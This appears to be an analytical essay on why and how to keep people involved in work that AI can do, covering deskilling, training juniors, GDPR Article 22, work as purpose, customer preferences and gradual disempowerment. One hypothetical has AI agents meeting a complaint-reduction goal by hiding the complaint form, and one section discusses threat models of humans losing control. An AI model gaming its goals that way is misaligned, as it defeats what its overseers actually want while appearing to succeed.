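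AI can still improve detection overall even if doctors lose skill by using it, because that loss hurts patients mainly when the AI is off. Suppose AI raises detection by two points when it's on, and habitual use lowers it by six points when it's off. Overall detection then improves as long as the clinic uses the AI in more than 75% of examinations. It rises by about 1.8 points if the clinic uses the AI in 98% of examinations, but falls by two points if it uses the AI in only half. These figures assume that the AI helps, and an earlier randomised trial of the same type of AI found that it didn't improve detection. They also leave out the errors that a less skilled doctor would fail to correct while the AI is on.

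### Skill as insurance

Skill that nobody uses day to day is a kind of insurance. It pays out if the AI breaks down, or if the supplier withdraws it, a regulator bans it or its price jumps. Like any insurance, it's worth buying if:

chance of losing the AI × loss that skilled people would prevent > cost of keeping them skilled

Suppose ten of the insurer's staff, who now do other work, each spend half a day a week settling claims without AI. At $60 an hour for 48 weeks, that costs $115,200 a year. Suppose also that this practice would let them settle 240 of the 1,000 daily claims if the AI failed, that they could settle none without it, and that the AI has a 5% chance each year of failing for a month of 20 working days. The practice then covers its cost only if settling a claim on time rather than a month late is worth more than $480, which is unlikely for small claims. A hospital or a power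 station could lose far more in a month, or even in an hour, so for them the practice would be worth its cost.

In the same example, settling all 1,000 claims by hand would take 42 people. When a firm relies on AI to do more work than its staff could handle, keeping a few employees practiced protects only its most urgent cases, however skilled they are. A contract with a second AI supplier might protect the rest for much less, but not against a regulator's ban or a fault that both systems share.

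Practice is still far cheaper than having a person approve every claim, which at $6 each would cost the insurer $1.44 million over the same 240 working days, more than 12 times as much. Approving the AI's answers would also be worse training, because staff wouldn't practice producing their own. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or failing that, training them in simulators. But a simulator can include only the faults somebody has thought of. Rotating staff through a unit that works without AI for a few weeks a year gives them more time to meet unusual cases.

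The same sessions can serve as an audit. The ten staff settle an average of 24 claims a day between them. If the AI also settles those claims and neither side sees the other's answer first, every disagreement points to a mistake by one of them. The insurer gets an independent check on the AI, and the staff get the feedback that most overseers lack. The audit helps the business much more than having staff ready for a breakdown does, and for small claims it's the better reason to pay for the practice.

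### Where the next experts come from

Practice sessions preserve skills that people already have, but juniors still have to learn them. They have usually learned through simple, repetitive work, such as drafting routine contracts or fixing small bugs, and AI tends to take over that work first.

When an AI can do a junior's work, the cost of training her shifts from clients to the firm. Suppose a junior costs $40 an hour and clients used to pay $40 for what she produced in that time, so she learned at no cost to the firm. If an AI now does the same work for $1, every hour she spends on it costs the firm $39 more than using the AI, or $39,000 over 1,000 hours. The firm gets that back only if she stays, and a competitor that trains no one can offer her a higher salary. Each firm might therefore sensibly stop training juniors, and the profession would run short of seniors ten years later. A trial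 of AI working alone at a single firm would not show this shortage.

There is little direct evidence that juniors are learning less. The Boston Consulting Group study found that self-automators gained no skills, while centaurs learned more about business and cyborgs learned more about using AI. But the study covered only one task, and the consultants chose their own methods. The pooled studies of programming students found no clear effect on learning. How much people learn probably depends on how they use the AI, and the centaurs' results suggest that people can learn from it if they ask it questions and do the work themselves.

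Firms can push juniors in that direction. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, recommends letting new employees experiment with AI when they join and giving them feedback on the results, so they learn where it works. She also suggests adding questions that make people stop and think before they start a conversation with it. Firms can also have juniors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, since in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis. Juniors can avoid that loss by practising on old cases whose outcomes are known, but clients won't pay for that work.

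How much of this training is worth paying for depends on what AI can do when today's juniors are senior, which nobody knows. Much of the money will have been wasted if AI no longer needs expert overseers by then. But if it still does, a profession that stopped training experts in 2026 would need many years to replace them. The possible losses are much larger in the second case, at least in work such as medicine, so it makes sense to keep training some juniors there even if they probably won't be needed. The argument is much weaker for jobs that people can learn in a few weeks.

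## Keeping people in the work for reasons other than results

If AI came to do every job better, more safely and more cheaply than people, arguments based on results, including the case for training juniors, would no longer justify keeping people in the work. Some people would still want humans involved because of what we owe to those affected by a decision, what work does for the worker, what customers want, and who holds power.

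These are arguments for meaningful participation, in which a person has the information, skill, time and authority to change the result. In some jobs it's hard to tell whether a person has all four.

### A clerk, a team and a patient

Suppose a clerk at a benefits office approves 400 files in an eight-hour day, each already decided by an AI. She has 72 seconds per file. She is allowed to reject any of them but has no time to find out whether she should, so she isn't meaningfully taking part in the decisions, even though her name is on every one.

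Suppose the office let the AI decide alone and had the caseworker hear appeals instead. If 5% of applicants appealed, she would get 20 files a day, with 24 minutes for each, enough to read the applicant's letter and make a phone call. She could now change results, for the same wage. But people who can't write a letter, or don't know the decision was wrong, won't appeal, so she should probably spend part of her day on files picked at random.

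It is harder to say whether a team is taking part in the work when it only sets goals for AI agents. Suppose the team asks for 20% fewer complaints, and the agents achieve this by hiding the complaint form. A team that sees only the number of complaints doesn't control what happens. Its members are taking part, as much as an architect takes part in constructing a building, if they can see what the agents did, understand it and order them to put the form back.

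A patient may also want a doctor to confirm an AI's diagnosis. In the trial of GPT-5 on kidney cases, doctors who saw the AI's suggestions were right less often than the AI alone, so a doctor who can change the diagnosis may leave the patient worse off. A doctor who always agrees is in the same position as the clerk. But she can still ask about symptoms that nobody told the AI about, explain what the disease will mean, and help choose a treatment. That choice depends on what the patient cares about, so the patient's own participation matters most here.

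### Decisions that somebody has to answer for

The argument from responsibility has three premises:

1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, there should be a person who can explain it, take the blame if it was wrong, and put it right.
2. An AI can't do this.
3. When an AI decides alone, there may be nobody else who can.

Philosophers call the situation in the third premise a responsibility gap. If a bank's AI refuses a loan for a bad reason, its developers didn't choose that refusal and the bank's staff may not understand it. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It worked out strategies that surprised its programmers, so they weren't meaningfully responsible for its particular moves.

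The main objection is that the law can close the gap without putting a person in charge of each decision. A court can make the bank pay for harm its AI causes, much as employers pay for their employees' mistakes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes assigning liability for AI agents' actions through "A-corps", legal entities with assets and a human owner.

Compensation is only part of answering for a decision, though. Someone refused a loan because of a stranger's debts wants the bank to correct the mistake, and needs somebody there who will listen to the explanation. A company can be liable without employing anyone who does that. This is a good argument for having a person hear complaints, but not for having one make or approve every decision, since the clerk with 72 seconds per file would only be someone to blame.

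European law largely reflects the same view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

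Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that the word "solely" has long been a concern, because an organisation might hope to escape the rule by having someone pass on the computer's answer. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

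According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22. The court left it to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

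By the same reasoning, the clerk's 400 approvals may legally count as automated decisions. That isn't certain, because the case was about a score that one organisation passed to another. It's also hard to tell whether someone draws "strongly" on a score. A lender that follows the score 98% of the time may be copying it, or may be checking each case and finding that the score is usually right. To tell which, a court would need to know what the loan officers looked at and how long they took.

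### Work as a source of purpose

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became the number one player. Danaher and Nyholm expect a similar loss in ordinary jobs. They argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that the size of an achievement depends on four things: how valuable the output is, how far it results from the worker's own actions rather than luck, how much effort or other sacrifice she makes, and whether she does it voluntarily.

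Automation tends to reduce the first three, even for people who keep their jobs. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm contributes less than one who plans it herself. Someone who maintains the machines is needed but, like a musician's road crew, doesn't perform. People who direct the machines keep the most, but Danaher and Nyholm expect most of those jobs to go to an elite few.

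This supports keeping people in the work only if they can't easily find competence, purpose and standing elsewhere, and if those benefits are worth some loss of output.

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates two versions of Danaher and Nyholm's claim. The weak version is that automation may open some gaps in achievement, and the strong version is that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. The weak version is easy to accept, but only the strong one gives a society much reason to hold automation back. The strong version is harder to establish because automation also makes new achievements possible. For example, the engineer who led GitHub's rewrite put far less effort into each line of code than he would have by hand, but he completed a project that the company could not previously afford. It is still unclear whether many people will get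 work like that.

Other writers doubt that people need jobs for purpose. Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that a world without work could free people to create and explore. A reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu in Boston Review questions the assumption that people without "meaningful employment" would lack a "viable social purpose". In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) describes a split between mainstream economists, who regard work as meaningful and want technology to complement it, and "post-work" writers, who regard work under capitalism as meaningless and want full automation. Both views seem too general, since a surgeon and a parcel packer would lose very different things if a machine took over their work. The packer might mainly miss the wage.

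The most damaging objection is that work kept only for the worker's sake is a pretence. The insurer whose AI makes four errors per 100 claims, where a person makes five, would pay an employee $480 a day to settle 24 claims by hand. The AI would settle them for $2.40 and make about one fewer wrong decision every four days. If the insurer paid her the same $480 to stay at home, its customers would be spared those extra errors, and she would probably realize this. Danaher and Nyholm accept that making a task arbitrarily harder earns nobody extra praise, and that autonomy and good morale may "ring hollow" for someone whose contribution is trivial.

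One reply is that people still run marathons although cars are faster. Danaher and Nyholm argue that Lee's victories at Go made the world neither better nor worse, but still deserved praise for the skill they showed. An activity can be worthwhile even when a machine does it better, provided everyone knows what it is for. This is a good defence of Go and amateur theatre, but it doesn't justify settling claims by hand when that leaves customers worse off.

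The argument from purpose is more useful for deciding how to arrange whatever human work remains. In the earlier insurance example, having a person settle the hard claims herself cost less and left fewer errors than having her review everything the AI decided. She would also have whole cases to work on instead of the AI's answers to check. Here the more meaningful job is also the cheaper one, and nobody has to pretend that her work is useful. If AI became better at the hard claims too, keeping people on them to give them purpose would harm customers, and it would be more honest to pay people an income instead.

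### Wanting to take part and wanting a person

People may prefer to be involved, and that preference counts for something even if acting on it lowers the score. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 287 people who played a computer game. Each person and an AI partner chased moving targets worth different numbers of points, aiming for a high team score. The researchers wrote five versions of the partner. The "Ignorant" one went for whatever gave it the most points, even if the person was already chasing it. The "Omit" one left the person's current target alone. The "Bottom-Feeder" also left that target alone, and went for the least valuable targets.

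Each participant played with two of the partners and chose a favourite, first in one version of the game and then in another with more or fewer targets. People chose the Ignorant partner in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. The gap between the person's score and the AI's predicted which partner people preferred, but neither score did so alone. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it.

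Teams scored about as well with the considerate Omit partner as with the Ignorant one, so people gave up few points by choosing it, which they did in 62% to 65% of its pairings. The Bottom-Feeder is better evidence that people will sacrifice points. When targets were scarce, it was the most popular partner, chosen in 67% of its pairings, although teams scored more with the Ignorant one. But participants got $5 for 25 minutes, and nothing suggests that choosing a weaker partner reduced their pay. Mayer and colleagues also didn't let participants have the AI play alone, which some might have chosen if the points had been worth something to them.

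Customers may pay more for work because a person made it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would do so for creative work. *Someday we will all be artists* explains why this preference could keep people in well-paid work however good AI becomes. If buyers want an object because a person spent 40 hours making it, one that a robot made in four seconds isn't the same product.

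But people don't always pay what they say they would. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew an AI had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. They drew a price at random and charged it only to readers who had offered at least that much, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure.

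Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, by 0.28 standard deviations, but their offers differed from other readers' by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. They were also willing to do nearly the same amount of typing to earn the ending. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for a human author, the label barely changed the offers.

This is good evidence against taking surveys at face value, but it covers only small sums and readers who were already halfway through. Someone choosing a novel in a shop, or a present for a friend, might care more about who wrote it. Telling people that a machine made something also doesn't always lower their ratings. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which it made people like paintings or music less. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of very short stories,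 although readers guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write when it had a human's name on it and six minutes when it had an AI's.

People seem more willing to pay for a human maker when the work is scarce. *Lessons from Alex Imas* describes an experiment in which making a piece of human-made art exclusive raised bids for it by 44%, a larger increase than for AI-made art. A record 159 million people went to Live Nation's shows in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026). That isn't evidence that AI increased attendance, and few jobs are like performing at a concert.

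In customer service, many people mainly want to be able to reach a person. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, and 87% said companies using generative AI must offer access to a human agent. About 80% of consumers prefer a human on the line and 40% would pay extra for one, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026). The car-rental company Hertz nevertheless sends half its calls to an AI, which has cut its cost per call by more than half.

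The preference for a human may need no special protection where customers can pay for one. If a call costs $6 with a person and $2.50 with an AI, a company can charge an extra $3.50 for the person and lose nothing. This works only if customers know whether a machine is doing the work and have a choice, which is a reason for labels and for a human option. Charging extra also makes human attention a luxury, which may be acceptable for car rental. At the benefits office, however, the people who most need to explain their situation are the least able to pay, so taxpayers would have to cover the $3.50.

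### If nobody needs your work

The last argument is that work gives people power. Governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies the work, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment in their 2025 paper of that name. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they expect it to happen in several domains at once. People would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI would produce much of the culture, and the state would run efficiently without democratic participation. Institutions would gradually stop serving human interests until nobody could reverse the change, even if no AI seized power.

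*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares replacing workers with AI to depending on oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to care about its citizens than one that taxes their wages. The paper overstates the point by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, as well as Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but its government still answers to voters. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are already strong.

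The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the capital. Their AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. On this view, the likelier danger is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the power. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to watch for a loss of control, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that letting AI make the decisions might be good if it reliably served human interests, since people are often "selfish, close-minded, incompetent".

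For anyone outside that small group, this isn't very reassuring. Someone who loses her savings today can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends or state benefits depends entirely on the government to enforce her claim. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* argues more generally that critics who work on the economy trust the state to correct it, and others trust culture to correct the state, but the economy, the state and culture would all need people less at the same time.

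Giving everyone a personal AI representative may not solve this either. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Smarter diplomats might end an arms race, or find new ways to threaten each other. The co-author isn't sure which, and there is hardly any evidence.

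Jedlička objects that these scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, fight back and change the course of the technology. That is plausible, but opposition probably works best while people are still needed, since a dockers' strike won't stop a port if machines can unload the ships.

Keeping people in jobs that AI could do wouldn't preserve their influence. If a law forces a benefits office to employ a clerk, she can't win anything by walking out, because the AI can carry on without her. Her job depends on whoever can repeal the law. The case for preserving influence is stronger for the few posts where a refusal can stop an abuse of power. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. An AI that obeys the ruler removes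 that obstacle. Elsewhere, preserving influence means keeping people in control of the work's aims through votes, courts, taxes and ownership.

### Who pays, and why one firm can't do it alone

None of the four arguments requires a person in every task, and involving people in only some tasks can cost much less. Suppose the insurer's AI settles 1,000 claims a day, 2% of customers appeal, and a person spends half an hour on each appeal at $60 an hour. Handling the appeals costs $600 a day, or 60 cents a claim, compared with $6,000 a day to have a person approve every claim.

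If every insurer pays to keep people in the work, customers bear most of the cost through higher premiums. If only one does, its owners bear the cost, because rivals' prices limit what it can charge. In public offices, taxpayers pay or applicants wait longer. Where the person makes the results worse, some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, such as a patient whose doctor overrules an AI's correct diagnosis. An adult can accept that risk for herself, but making staff feel useful is not a good reason for a hospital to impose it on her.

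Competition makes it hard to keep paying for human reviewers, because a rival without them can charge less. Even if two insurers would both like to keep approving claims by hand, the first to stop gains customers and profit, and the other must follow or shrink. If customers behave like the readers in Abel and Johnson's study, who rated the AI's story lower but offered the same money for it, they won't reward the firm that keeps its reviewers.

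A law can remove the advantage of leaving people out by applying to every competitor, as Article 22 of the GDPR does for firms that make decisions about people in the EU. It can't do so for work that moves easily across borders. Governments that compete with each other face the same problem as the insurers, on a larger scale.

A tax on AI could pay for some human involvement, or for the people AI displaces. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing AI use by the token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) before governments lose their reason to care. But a token tax raises little when AI is cheap. At 10 cents a claim, a 10% tax raises one cent, and paying for the appeals would take a 600% tax. A tax on the insurer's profits would raise more, because most of the money it saves by replacing people doesn't appear in its computing bill.
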